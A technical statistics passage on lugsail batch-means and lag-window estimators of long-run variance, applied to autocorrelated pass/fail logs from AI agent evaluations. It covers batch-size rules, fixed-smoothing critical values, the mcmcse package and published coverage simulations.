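Nobody knows the leading bias of a real log, because Γ depends on the unknown autocovariances. But its ratio at two block lengths is known. If the bias at b is B, the bias at the shorter length b/r is r^q × B. The lugsail estimator uses this ratio to remove B without estimating it:

lugsail estimate = [estimate(b) − c × estimate(b/r)] / (1 − c),

with r at least 1 and c between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − c makes the two weights add up to one, so the combination is right whenever both estimates are right. Its leading bias is

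(B − c × r^q × B) / (1 − c) = B × (1 − c r^q)/(1 − c).

Setting c = 1/r^q makes the factor zero, which gives the zero lugsail. A larger c makes the factor negative, so a downward bias becomes an upward one. Vats and Flegal suggest c = 2/(1 + r^q) for the over lugsail, which makes the factor −1. Its leading-order bias is then the same size as the original estimator's, but upward.

| | Batch means or Bartlett (q = 1) | Tukey-Hanning or other q = 2 window | Bias factor |
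|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimator | c = 0 | c = 0 | 1 |
| Zero lugsail | r = 2, c = 1/2 | r = 2, c = 1/4 | 0 |
| Over lugsail | r = 3, c = 1/2 | r = 3, c = 1/5 | −1 |

With c = 1/2, the formula is twice the estimate at b minus the estimate at b/r. If the original estimator converges to the long-run variance as the log grows, its lugsail version does too, because both biases vanish as b increases.

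The direction of the over lugsail's bias depends on the sign of the correlation. If the correlation is negative, so that good results tend to follow bad ones, Γ can be positive and the plain batch means estimate too large. The zero lugsail still cancels the leading bias term, but the over lugsail would underestimate the variance.

### Why weights above 1 help

For a spectral estimator, combining two estimates is the same as using one new window:

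w_L(x) = [w(x) − c × w(rx)] / (1 − c).

With b = 30, the over lugsail version of the Bartlett window has a weight of 1 at lag 0. The weight rises to 1.33 at lag 10, returns to 1 at lag 15 and falls to 0 at lag 30. The window is named after the lugsail, a four-cornered sail that hangs from a spar, because its plot has a similar shape.

The extra weight at short lags makes up for covariance that the window misses at long lags. When correlation is positive and decays gradually, the covariances at short and long lags have the same sign, so giving short lags weights above one brings the total closer to its true value. Covariances at short lags also have the smallest relative error when estimated from a log.

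Berg and Politis, in *Higher-Order estimation of s-th order spectra with flat-top lag-windows*, had earlier required weights between −1 and 1. They remarked that their theory would work with any bounded window but saw "no benefit" in values above 1. This was reasonable for their purpose. They wanted to estimate a whole spectrum with a small mean squared error and already had windows that removed the leading bias, so a window that deliberately adds an upward bias would not have helped.

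For a confidence interval, the direction of the error also matters. If the long-run variance is 19, estimates of 13 and 25 have the same squared error. But in the 900-result log, a nominal 95% interval with the width implied by 13 would contain the true pass rate in about 90% of repetitions, while one with the width implied by 25 would contain it in about 98%. Vats and Flegal accept that their estimator has a larger asymptotic mean squared error than plain batch means, but argue that mean squared error is the wrong criterion for intervals and tests.

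### Flat-top windows and the jackknife

Politis and Romano proposed a zero lugsail window in 1995, before it had that name. Their trapezoidal window equals 1 up to half of b and then falls in a straight line to zero, as the Bartlett lugsail window does with r = 2 and c = 1/2. McElroy and Politis (2022), in *Estimating the Spectral Density at Frequencies Near Zero*, give it as a leading example of a flat-top window, which has a weight of exactly 1 up to some lag before it starts to fall.

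Flat-top windows cancel the Γ/b term and every higher-order term of the same kind, because they are flat near zero. The remaining window bias depends only on how fast the autocovariances decay. If they decay geometrically, as in the 900-result log, the window bias also decays geometrically in b.

Liu and Flegal (2018), in *Weighted batch means estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, applied the flat-top window to batch means. Their general estimator sums squared deviations for every block length from 1 to b, weighted by the second difference of the window. The second difference is zero where the window is straight, so a window made of straight pieces needs only the block lengths at which it bends. The trapezoidal flat-top window bends at b/2 and b, so it needs only two ordinary batch means calculations.

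Like the lugsail, the jackknife reduces bias by combining estimates whose biases have a known ratio. Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal note that a standard jackknife correction for windows is the lugsail with c = 1/2 and r = √2, which removes the leading bias term when q = 2. *Jackknifed Variance Estimators for Simulation Output Analysis*, by Dingeç, Alexopoulos and colleagues, applies the jackknife to batch means, overlapping batch means and a third family of estimators. Vats and Flegal added the option of overcorrecting, so that the leading bias term changes sign.

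### The 900-result log

The log in which passes and failures persist shows how much of this theory survives at a realistic length. Its autocovariance at lag k is 0.24 × 0.9^k. In units of 0.24, the long-run variance is 19, Γ is −180, and

V(m) = 19 − 180 × (1 − 0.9^m)/m.

For the whole log this gives V(900) = 18.8. The exact formula for the expected batch means estimate then needs only V at each block length:

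| Block length b | Blocks a | V(b) | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 13.254 | (30 × 13.254 − 18.8) / 29 = 13.06 |
| 15 | 60 | 9.471 | (60 × 9.471 − 18.8) / 59 = 9.31 |
| 10 | 90 | 7.276 | (90 × 7.276 − 18.8) / 89 = 7.15 |

At a batch size of b = 30, batch means underestimates the long-run variance of 19 by 5.94. Of this shortfall, 4.90 comes from pairs of results that are less than 30 places apart but fall in different batches, 0.85 from pairs 30 or more places apart, and 0.19 from centring on the sample mean.

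The lugsail estimates follow by subtraction. To turn each value into a standard error, multiply by 0.24, divide by 900 and take the square root:

| Estimator | Expected value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch means, b = 30 | 13.06 | √(0.24 × 13.06 / 900) = 5.9 points |
| Zero lugsail | 2 × 13.06 − 9.31 = 16.81 | √(0.24 × 16.81 / 900) = 6.7 points |
| Over lugsail | 2 × 13.063 − 7.147 = 18.98 | √(0.24 × 18.98 / 900) = 7.1 points |
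| True value | 18.8 | √(0.24 × 18.8 / 900) = 7.1 points |

These are averages over many logs, so a single log can give a very different answer.

The over lugsail estimate looks almost exact here, partly by luck. Leading-order theory predicts that it should overshoot by 6 and come out at 25. The theory describes batch means well at b = 30, where it predicts 13.0. It fails at b = 10, where it predicts 1.0 but the expected estimate is 7.15, because blocks of ten are too short when the correlation is still 0.35 at lag ten. Since the b = 10 estimate is less biased than predicted, subtracting it gives a smaller upward correction, which happens to remove almost all the bias of the b = 30 estimate on this log.

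The zero lugsail estimate is too low for the same reason. Its window gives less than full weight to every lag beyond 15, where this log still has plenty of covariance. This lowers the estimate by about 1.96, and centring lowers it by another 0.22.

With 10,000 results from the same process and b = 100, the estimators behave much closer to the way the theory describes. The true value is 19.0, and the expected values are 17.2 for batch means, 19.0 for the zero lugsail and 20.7 for the over lugsail (with shorter blocks of 33). The over lugsail's standard error is about 4% too large, which most evaluators would probably accept.

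### The price in variance

Subtracting one noisy estimate from twice another makes the result noisier. For batch means, Vats and Flegal prove that the variance of the lugsail estimate, relative to plain batch means with the same b, approaches

1/r + (r − 1) / [r × (1 − c)²].

The zero lugsail (r = 2) has 2.5 times the variance of the estimate at b, and the over lugsail (r = 3) has 3 times. If the estimate at b has variance 1, the estimate at b/r has variance 1/r because it uses r times as many blocks, and their covariance is also 1/r. With c = 1/2, the lugsail estimate is twice the first minus the second, so its variance is 4 + 1/r − 4/r.

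In a log with 30 blocks that are long compared with the range of the autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the plain estimate is about 26% of the long-run variance, compared with 41% for the zero lugsail and 45% for the over lugsail. The standard error is proportional to the square root of the variance estimate, so its relative error is about half as large, at 13%, 20% and 22% respectively. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to form an interval doesn't account for this noise. The next section explains how to allow for it with a larger critical value.

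If the scores are independent, Γ is zero and the evaluator pays this price for nothing.

Overlapping blocks reduce the noise. Instead of 30 separate blocks, the overlapping batch means estimator uses all 871 blocks of 30 consecutive results in the 900-result log. For long logs it is practically the same as the Bartlett spectral estimator. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia report that the variance of ordinary batch means is 1.5 times as large, and Liu and Flegal find a ratio of 1.875 for the flat-top versions. On a common scale, the variances are:

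| | Separate blocks | Bartlett lag window |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.67 |
| Zero lugsail (r = 2, c = 1/2) | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Over lugsail (r = 3, c = 1/2) | 3 | 1.70 |

A zero lugsail with a Bartlett window is therefore only a third more variable than plain batch means. The usual argument for separate blocks is that they are faster to compute, but speed hardly matters for an evaluation log with thousands of scores rather than millions. However, centring lowers the lag-window estimate more than the separate-block estimate. In the 900-result log, the expected values are about 12.5, 16.0 and 18.0 for the lag window, compared with 13.1, 16.8 and 19.0 for separate blocks.

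Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal list a variance constant of 2.33 for the over lugsail with a Bartlett window. Their figure appears to be for r = 2 and c = 2/3, which gives 2.33, while r = 3 and c = 1/2 gives 1.70. Both settings have a bias factor of −1, so they reverse the leading bias equally, but r = 3 and c = 1/2 has lower variance.

### When the estimate is negative

The lugsail estimate can be negative because it is a difference, unlike the batch means estimate, which is a sum of squares. With c = 1/2, it is negative whenever the estimate from short blocks is more than twice the estimate from long ones, and the standard error is then undefined because a negative variance has no real square root.

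In an extreme case, an agent passes 15 jobs, fails the next 15, and repeats the pattern through all 900. Every block of 30 averages exactly 50%, so the estimate at b = 30 is zero. At b = 15, the block averages alternate between 0 and 1, and the estimate is 15/59 × 60 × 0.25 = 3.8. The zero lugsail estimate is then −3.8. A scheduler that alternates between easy and hard batches of jobs could produce a milder version of this pattern.

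Chance alone can also make the estimate negative when there are few blocks. If the scores are independent and the block averages are roughly normal, the zero lugsail is negative about 6% of the time with 10 blocks and about 0.2% of the time with 30. Positive correlation makes negative estimates rarer, because the long blocks then tend to give the larger estimate. In the 900-result log, a negative estimate would practically never happen by chance. A negative estimate is therefore a good reason to plot the log and look for cycles, or to question whether the log is long enough for the method.

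The published repairs were mostly designed for other purposes:

- McElroy and Politis, like Berg and Politis, replace a negative estimate with zero. This reduces the squared error of a spectrum estimate, but it would give an evaluator a confidence interval of zero width.
- Vats and Flegal repair the covariance matrix of several averages, such as an agent's pass rate, cost and completion time. They convert it to a correlation matrix and raise any eigenvalue that is zero or negative to a small positive number, which shrinks as the log grows. The conversion divides by the square roots of the individual variance estimates, so it doesn't work if one of those is negative. With a single score there is nothing else to repair.
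- The R package mcmcse goes back to the original estimate at block length b. This always gives a usable number if the block averages differ, but it is the downward-biased number that the correction was supposed to replace.

For a single score, only the last repair gives a usable standard error. An evaluator who uses it should report that the lugsail correction failed.

### The algorithm

For a log of n scores and an estimator based on batch means:

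1. Put the scores in the order in which the agent produced them and compute their average.
2. Choose a block length b and the settings r and c. The next section covers these choices. For batch means, r = 2 and c = 1/2 gives the zero lugsail, and r = 3 and c = 1/2 gives the over lugsail.
3. Cut the log into a = n/b consecutive blocks, rounding a down and leaving out any scores at the end that don't fill a block. Average each block.
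4. Subtract the overall average from each block average, square the differences, add them up and multiply by b/(a − 1). This is estimate(b).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with blocks of length b/r, rounded down, to get estimate(b/r).
6. Compute [estimate(b) − c × estimate(b/r)] / (1 − c). If the result is zero or negative, look for a cycle or a log that is too short. If neither has a remedy, use estimate(b) and say so.
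7. Divide by n and take the square root. This is the standard error of the average.

A block length b that is divisible by r works best, because rounding b/r slightly changes the ratio of the two biases. If step 3 leaves many scores over, a nearby block length may leave fewer.

The running time grows in proportion to n, because each of the two passes reads the log once. Vats and Flegal timed over-lugsail estimators on 100,000 observations of ten variables. Batch means took 0.01 seconds, and a directly computed Bartlett window took 7.6 seconds. The quadratic spectral window, which gives some weight to every lag, took 37 minutes. A fast Fourier transform removes most of the difference. Using one, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia computed a spectral lugsail estimate from 200,000 draws of 19 variables in 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for lugsail batch means. For 900 scores, any of these methods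 is practically instant.

### Software

Flegal, Hughes and colleagues (2025) document version 1.5-1 of the mcmcse package, dated September 2025, in *Monte Carlo Standard Errors for MCMC*. The function `mcse` takes a single series and returns its average and standard error. By default it uses batch means with r = 3, which gives the over lugsail. Setting r = 2 gives the zero lugsail, and r = 1 gives plain batch means. Flegal and colleagues advise against values above 5. The effective sample size function, `ess`, uses the same defaults.

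The package chooses a block length by fitting an autoregressive model to the series, unless the user supplies one. The option `size = "sqroot"` instead uses the square root of n, rounded down. For the 900-result log, `mcse(scores, size = "sqroot", r = 3)` uses blocks of 30 and 10, as in the example above.

The user can set r but not c, which the source code of `mcse.multi` fixes at 0.5 for every method, though the manual doesn't explain this. This value is right for batch means and the Bartlett window. For the Tukey-Hanning window, where q is 2, the default r = 3 gives a bias factor of (1 − 4.5)/0.5 = −7 rather than the intended −1, and r = 2 gives −2 rather than zero. An evaluator who wants a standard lugsail setting should avoid `method = "tukey"` or combine the estimates by hand.

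The code also switches the correction off when b is less than 2r, which by default means blocks of five or fewer. If the lugsail variance is not positive, the code returns the original estimate. `mcse` gives no warning of either change because its source file, *R/mcmcse.R*, requests only the estimates and not the diagnostic messages. Calling `mcse.multi` with `blather = TRUE` shows the block length, the method used and any adjustment.

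The package offers overlapping blocks through `method = "obm"`, which should have the lower variance of the lag-window estimator while still correcting most of the centring loss. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia describe lugsail combinations of overlapping estimators as an open problem, although the leading bias is the same as for non-overlapping blocks.

Outside R, any routine that computes a Newey-West variance works if the user can set the number of lags. With L lags, Newey and West's formula gives lag k a weight of 1 − k/(L + 1), so b is L + 1. For an over lugsail with b = 30, an evaluator would run the routine with 29 lags and again with 9, then subtract the second variance from twice the first. If the routine reports standard errors, the evaluator needs to square them before doing this calculation.

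## Choosing the batch size, the lugsail settings and the critical value

To use a lugsail estimator, an evaluator has to choose a batch size b (the block length in the steps above), the settings r and c, and a multiplier that turns the standard error into an interval. The batch size matters most, because the usual values of r and c won't make up for batches that are far too short for the correlation in the log.

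### The batch size

Longer batches have less bias, but there are fewer of them, and a variance estimated from a handful of averages is noisy. For plain batch means on the 900-result log, where rho is 0.9, the trade looks like this:

| Batch size b | Batches | Expected estimate (true value 18.8) | Approximate noise (standard deviation as a share of the estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 13.1 | 26% |
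| 45 | 20 | 14.8 | 32% |
| 90 | 10 | 16.8 | 47% |
| 180 | 5 | 17.8 | 71% |

The traditional way to settle the trade is to minimise the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For plain batch means it is approximately

(Γ/b)² + (2b/n) × (long-run variance)².

The first term falls as b grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = [Γ / long-run variance]^(2/3) × n^(1/3),

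where Γ counts as positive. When the autocorrelation at lag k is rho^k, the ratio in brackets is 2 rho / (1 − rho²), or 9.5 for the 900-result log, and the best b is 43.

Many people use the square root of n instead, which is 30 here. According to *Optimal batch sizes for variance estimators in MCMC* (Liu, Vats and Flegal, 2019), researchers knew that the best batch size grows like n^(1/3), but in MCMC nobody had worked out how to estimate the constant in front of it. Flegal and Jones suggested the square root because it needs no constant, though they knew it was not optimal. With rho at 0.9, the square root gives shorter batches than the n^(1/3) formula up to about 8,000 results and longer ones after that.

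Liu and colleagues estimate the constant by fitting an autoregressive model to the log, which gives both Γ and the long-run variance in closed form. The fitted model only sets the batch size, so it doesn't have to be right. They argue that stability matters more in this first step, since a user can't be expected to repeat it until the answer stops changing.

Econometricians usually start from Andrews (1991), in *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, who also minimised a form of mean squared error. For the Bartlett window and a single series, the formula in SAS's *The AUTOREG Procedure* reduces to

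b = 1.1447 × [2 rho / (1 − rho²)]^(2/3) × n^(1/3).

This is the batch means formula multiplied by the cube root of 1.5, because the Bartlett estimator is less noisy and can use a larger b. It gives 49 lags for the 900-result log.

Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal misprint this rule in their equation 16, where the denominator has (1 − rho)² instead of the 1 − rho² in Andrews's rule. At rho = 0.9 the misprint makes b about seven times too large, at 352 lags out of 900. It is clearly a slip, because they give the quantity correctly for the Bartlett window earlier in the paper.

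The textbook version of the rule has the opposite problem. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, trace the common choice of 0.75 × n^(1/3) to Andrews's formula with rho set to 0.25. The textbook rule gives eight lags for the 900-result log. For 241 daily returns it gives five, the number Chen and Wang used for their trading agents. In simulated regressions with 200 observations and a rho of 0.7, nominal 5% tests based on the textbook rule rejected a true hypothesis 18% of the time.

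Lazarus and colleagues recommend 1.3 × √n instead, together with the larger critical values described below. In the same simulation, this lowered the rate to 10.8%. The constant 1.3 comes from a loss function that penalises false rejections much more heavily than lost power, and it assumes a rho of 0.7. For a rho of 0.9, their constant is 2.42, which gives 73 lags on the 900-result log. They designed the rule for the plain Bartlett estimator and excluded estimators that can produce negative estimates, so it doesn't directly apply to lugsail estimators.

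Minimising the mean squared error doesn't work for the zero lugsail at all. Its leading bias is zero, so the formula sees only the variance and picks b = 0. Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal choose b by its effect on the error rate of a test instead. For a 5% test of one average, their rule works as follows:

1. Approximate the share of the long-run variance that lies beyond lag b as 2 rho² / (1 + rho) × rho^b.
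2. Multiply that share by 0.115 to get the increase in the test's error rate.
3. Take the smallest b for which the increase is no more than a tolerance τ = 0.224 / (n × |ln rho|).

Solving for b gives

b = ln[ (τ / 0.115) × (1 + rho) / (2 rho²) ] / ln rho.

At the chosen b, lengthening the window by another 1% of the log would lower the predicted error rate by only about 0.22 percentage points. For the 900-result log, τ is 0.0024 and b is 35. In simulations with strong correlation, the rule brought error rates closer to 5% than the older rules did (see the next section).

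The rules differ most when the correlation is strong. For a log of 900 results they give:

| Rule | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.9 | rho = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.3 × √n (Lazarus and colleagues) | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Mean squared error, plain batch means | 12 | 43 | 130 |
| Mean squared error, Bartlett window (Andrews) | 13 | 49 | 149 |
| Zero lugsail (Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal) | 7 | 35 | 109 |

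The zero lugsail rule is probably best treated as a minimum, because it covers only the covariance beyond lag b, which is about 2% of the total in the 900-result log. The zero lugsail version of the Bartlett window starts to fall at b/2, so with b = 36 it loses nearly 7% of the total, including that 2%.

Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal also suggest a way to adapt the rule to the over lugsail, but it makes the batches too short for this log. The adapted rule assumes the deliberate overcorrection is as large as the theory predicts, so it gives only about 10 lags. Batches of 10 and 3 would give an expected estimate of 11.6, far below 18.8.

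Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia describe the choice of batch size for lugsail batch means as an open problem. Because batch means and the Bartlett window have the same leading bias, the Bartlett window's zero lugsail value is a reasonable stopgap for the batch size in both the zero and over lugsail settings. For the 900-result log, a batch size of 36 is convenient because it gives 25 equal batches and is divisible by 2 and 3. The expected estimate is then 17.5 for the zero lugsail and 19.7 for the over lugsail.

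### Zero, adaptive or over lugsail

The published settings depend on rho. For batch means, Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia give these:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Setting | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | Zero lugsail | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | Adaptive lugsail | 2 | [ln(n/b) + 1] / [2 ln(n/b) + 1] |
| 0.95 to 1 | Over lugsail | 3 | 1/2 |

Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal recommend the plain estimator for negative correlation. They also allow the over lugsail for some logs with a rho below 0.95, so their upper boundary is less sharp.

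The adaptive setting overcorrects in short logs and approaches the zero lugsail as the number of batches grows. With n = 900 and b = 30, c is 0.564. To leading order, this replaces the original downward bias with an upward bias about 29% as large. The expected estimate for the 900-result log is 17.9, between the zero lugsail's 16.8 and the over lugsail's 19.0.

For batch means, though, the adaptive setting has slightly more variance here than the over lugsail (3.13 times that of the plain estimate, compared with 3). The over lugsail therefore does a little better on both counts, even though this log falls under the adaptive setting in the table.

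The cut-offs also need a value for rho, and the estimate from the log tends to be too low because subtracting the log's average removes some of the slow variation that makes neighbouring scores alike. For a first-order autoregression, the estimate is too low by approximately (1 + 4 rho)/n on average, by a standard approximation. In a log of 100 results, a true rho of 0.96 would be estimated at about 0.91 on average, which would lead to using the wrong row of the table.

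With 900 results the shortfall is only about 0.005, but it can still matter when rho is close to 1. The implied long-run variance is (1 + rho)/(1 − rho) times the variance of one score, so an estimate of 0.975 instead of 0.98 lowers this multiple from 99 to 79. An evaluator whose estimate falls just below a cut-off should therefore use the setting for stronger correlation.

### When the batches are too short

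Suppose the agent still passes 60% of 900 jobs, but rho is 0.98. Passes come in stretches of 125 on average and failures in stretches of about 83, so the log contains only four or five of each. n times the variance of the average is about 94 times the variance of a single result, so the average is only as precise as one taken from fewer than ten independent results.

With the square-root rule, the over lugsail uses batches of 30 and 10. Their expected estimates are 22.4 and 8.4, which combine to

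2 × 22.4 − 8.4 = 36.4.

The standard error is 9.8 points instead of 15.8, which is √(36.4/93.6) = 0.62 of what it should be. A nominal 95% interval based on it covers the true pass rate about 78% of the time, before accounting for the estimator's own noise.

The "over" in "over-lugsail" is misleading here because it refers only to the leading bias term. In this log, results 30 places apart still have a correlation of 0.55, so even the longer batches capture only a fraction of the covariance.

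Longer batches help, but the log contains fewer of them. The expected estimate rises to 75 with batches of 90 and 30, and to 92, which is almost right, with batches of 150 and 50. However, the second estimate uses only six long batches, so it could easily be off by a factor of two, and only a longer log would really fix this.

If b is long enough, the autocorrelation at lag b should be close to zero, and doubling b should not raise the estimate much. For the log with rho at 0.9, doubling b from 30 to 60 raises the expected over-lugsail estimate from 19.0 to 20.7. With rho at 0.98, the same change raises it from 36 to 60. A single log is too noisy for small changes to mean much, but a large increase suggests that b was too short.

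Econometricians sometimes use prewhitening for this kind of data. They fit an autoregression, estimate the long-run variance of the residuals, and scale the result back up. Li and Hurvich (2025), in *Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation*, choose the order of the autoregression and the bandwidth together by cross-validation. Prewhitening can remove much of the bias, but it is sensitive to errors in the estimated autoregression. For a first-order model, the scaling factor is 1/(1 − rho)², so estimating rho as 0.975 when it is really 0.98 makes the factor 36% too small.

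### Batches and task boundaries

Batch edges can also cause trouble when a log contains groups of related scores. In the earlier example, with 8 rollouts per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.80, batches of 8 reproduce the clustered result of 6.6 times the variance of one score if the log is sorted by task.

Now apply the zero lugsail with batches of 8 and 4. Each batch of 4 contains half a task, so its expected estimate, with many tasks, is 1 + 3 × 0.80 = 3.4. The combination is

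2 × 6.6 − 3.4 = 9.8,

which makes the standard error 22% too large. The batches of 8 had no bias to correct, because no correlated pair crossed their edges. The shorter batches do cut through correlated pairs, and the lugsail formula treats the difference between the two estimates as a sign that the longer batches have lost covariance too.

With batches of 16 and 8, both estimates are 6.6, so the lugsail estimate is also 6.6. Both batch sizes therefore need to be multiples of the number of rollouts per task. For the over lugsail with 8 rollouts per task, the smallest batch sizes that work are 24 and 8.

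Default settings can easily miss this. For the 256 rollouts in the example, the square-root rule gives b = 16, which happens to fit. But the over lugsail then divides b by 3 and rounds down to 5, so the estimate is 9.8 again.

If tasks are the only source of correlation, a clustered standard error is simpler and doesn't require aligning batches with tasks. Alignment matters when one persistent agent works through the tasks in groups, so that scores are correlated both within a task and from one task to the next. If tasks have different numbers of rollouts and each task should count equally, the evaluator can average each task's scores first and apply the lugsail estimator to the averages.

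### Fixed-smoothing critical values

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if we knew the standard error exactly. The usual justification lets the batch size b grow more slowly than n, so that the number of batches goes to infinity and the noise in the variance estimate disappears. With 30 batches, the noise remains. An interval is more likely to miss the true value when the variance estimate is low, and the extra width when the estimate is high doesn't fully compensate.

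Fixed-smoothing theory instead keeps b at a fixed fraction of n as the log grows. The variance estimate then stays random even in the limit, and the multiplier has to allow for it. For lugsail lag windows, Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal prove that the error of the average divided by its estimated standard error approaches the distribution of

Z / √Q,

where Z is a standard normal variable and Q is an independent random variable that represents the noisy variance estimate. The distribution of Q depends on the window and on b/n, but not on the autocovariances. The unknown long-run variance appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

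This makes the critical value easy to simulate, because independent normal numbers will do in place of a correlated log. The same reasoning applies to batch means if the batches are long enough for their averages to be nearly independent and normal. For the over lugsail with 30 batches of 30 and 90 batches of 10, the steps are:

1. Draw 90 independent standard normal numbers, one for each batch of 10.
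2. Treat them as a log of 90 scores and compute the over lugsail estimate with batches of 3 and 1. These stand in for the batches of 30 and 10.
3. Multiply the average of the 90 numbers by √90 and divide it by the square root of the estimate. If the estimate is zero or negative, use the same fallback as for the real log.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and ignore the signs of the results. The value that 95% of them do not exceed is the critical value.

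To find the critical value for a lag window, the evaluator can simulate 900 independent numbers and apply the window with its actual b. This value also allows for the variance lost by centring on the log's own average. The batch means formula mostly corrects for that loss by dividing by a − 1.

Matched degrees of freedom offer a shortcut, though only as a heuristic. When a variance estimate has ν degrees of freedom, in the sense of the ordinary t distribution, its relative variance is 2/ν. Plain batch means with 30 batches has 29 degrees of freedom. The over lugsail has three times the variance, so it behaves roughly like an estimate with 30/3 = 10 degrees of freedom:

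| Estimator with 30 batches | Matched degrees of freedom | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain batch means | 29 | 2.05 |
| Zero lugsail | 30/2.5 = 12 | 2.18 |
| Over lugsail | 30/3 = 10 | 2.23 |

Lazarus and colleagues describe the same idea for lag windows, where it goes back to the statistician John Tukey in 1949. The approximation makes the critical value slightly too small for lugsail estimators, because they are differences and so come close to zero more often than an ordinary variance estimate does. For the over lugsail with 30 batches, a numerical calculation gives a critical value nearer 2.3. Using 2.23 instead lowers coverage by about half a percentage point.

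With 10 batches the heuristic is no longer safe, because the over lugsail estimate is negative about 8% of the time for independent scores, and the critical value depends heavily on the fallback. Simulation at least accounts for the fallback.

For the 900-result log, a standard error of 7.1 points and a multiplier of 2.23 give an interval from about 44% to 76%, compared with 46% to 74% using 1.96. The larger multiplier doesn't correct bias, because the simulated numbers behind it are independent and have no covariance that short batches could leave out. In the log with rho at 0.98, the standard error would still be only 0.62 of its proper size on average.

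Ready-made software covers only some of these cases. The Stata package harreg, announced in *New package on SSC*, uses fixed-smoothing critical values for the Newey-West estimator and for an estimator based on cosine waves, which Lazarus and colleagues recommend for testing a single quantity. The cosine estimator needs no simulation because its critical values come from the ordinary t distribution, with one degree of freedom per cosine. For 900 results, the constants from Lazarus and colleagues give 37 cosines if rho is 0.7 and 16 if it is 0.9.

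## How close the intervals come to their stated coverage

In simulations, lugsail intervals usually come closer to their stated coverage than plain ones, but their coverage is still too low when the correlation is strong and the series is short. Most of the published tests come from MCMC and regression, and many involve more than an interval around one average.

### Joint regions for several averages

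Vats and Flegal tested joint confidence regions. A joint region is an ellipsoid meant to contain several true averages at once, so it needs an estimate of their whole covariance matrix. In one test they simulated ten series together, each a first-order autoregression with a rho of 0.95. They set b to the square root of n, repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a nominal 90% region contained the true averages:

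| Points | Batch means | Zero lugsail | Over lugsail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 74% | 82% |
| 50,000 | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 86% | 88% |

Intervals from the over lugsail estimator come closest to their stated coverage at every series length, and their advantage is largest when data are scarce. Their coverage is still below 90% with 100,000 points.

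A joint region for ten averages is much harder to get right than an interval for one. With 5,000 points and batches of 70, batch means captures about 73% of the long-run variance of each series. That bias alone would lower the joint coverage from 90% to about 69%. Noise lowers it further, to 54%, because the estimator has only 71 batches from which to estimate the covariance matrix's 55 separate entries. For a single average, the same bias and noise imply coverage of about 83% for batch means, 88% for the zero lugsail and 90% for the over lugsail.

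At 50,000 points, the over lugsail region is slightly larger on average than the region based on the true covariance matrix, yet its coverage is only 88%. Noise explains this too, because an estimate that is right or a little high on average can still be too low in some directions, and the usual critical value doesn't account for that.

Vats and Flegal found a similar pattern in strongly correlated MCMC draws from a Bayesian logistic regression predicting heart disease from the records of 4,238 people. With 10,000 draws, coverage of a joint 90% region was 37% with batch means, 47% with the zero lugsail and 62% with the over lugsail. With 100,000 draws, it was 78%, 79% and 85%. The true averages are unknown, so Vats and Flegal measured coverage against the average of 100 separate chains of a million draws each.

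The correction helped far less in a shorter regression test. Here the errors and the five explanatory variables were all autocorrelated, and the region covered the five coefficients. These are the results for a Bartlett window, again at a nominal 90%:

| Points | rho | Plain | Zero lugsail | Over lugsail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| 500 | 0.7 | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 55% | 53% | 58% |
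| 1,000 | 0.9 | 66% | 67% | 72% |

With 500 points and a rho of 0.9, the zero lugsail made coverage slightly worse, probably because its extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias. Changing the window helped more than the lugsail correction. A plain Tukey-Hanning window had 58.4% coverage, compared with 57.5% for the over lugsail version of the Bartlett window, both far below the stated 90%.

### Intervals for one average

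A confidence interval for a single pass rate is an easier problem. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia studied it for a normal first-order autoregression, with batches of length √n and a nominal level of 95%. After 200,000 draws at a rho of 0.98, plain batch means still gave only about 93.5% coverage. (Their text gives this figure for a rho of 0.92, but their bias formula gives about 94.6% there.) Coverage with the zero and adaptive lugsail settings also approached 95% from below, but faster. Coverage with the over lugsail setting started below 95%, rose above it, and then fell back toward it.

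The main argument for the over lugsail is that its intervals err on the wide side, so they cover the true value at least as often as stated. But this happens only "following an initial simulation effort", and an evaluation log may end before that point, as the 900-result log with a rho of 0.98 does.

### Error rates in short series

Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal simulated series of 200 to 1,000 points, about the length of many evaluation logs. They report error rates of tests rather than coverage, but the two are equivalent here because a 5% test rejects the true value exactly when the matching 95% interval misses it.

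Their task was to test one coefficient in a regression, with 1,000 simulations per setting. The classical method combines a plain Bartlett window, the bandwidth that minimises mean squared error and the ordinary critical value. Their own procedure changes all three. It uses the zero lugsail, their new bandwidth rule and fixed-smoothing critical values. They also tested the zero lugsail with an older bandwidth rule, which helps to show where the improvement comes from. With a rho of 0.9, the error rates were:

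| Points | Classical method | Zero lugsail, older rule, ordinary critical value | Zero lugsail, older rule, fixed-smoothing critical value | Zero lugsail, new rule, fixed-smoothing critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19.3% | 21.2% | 18.9% | 15.1% |
| 500 | 12.4% | 12.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% |

With 200 data points, the zero lugsail on its own had worse coverage than the classical method. Adding the fixed-smoothing critical value raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points, and adding the new bandwidth rule raised it by another 3.8. The full procedure still rejected a true value three times as often as it should have.

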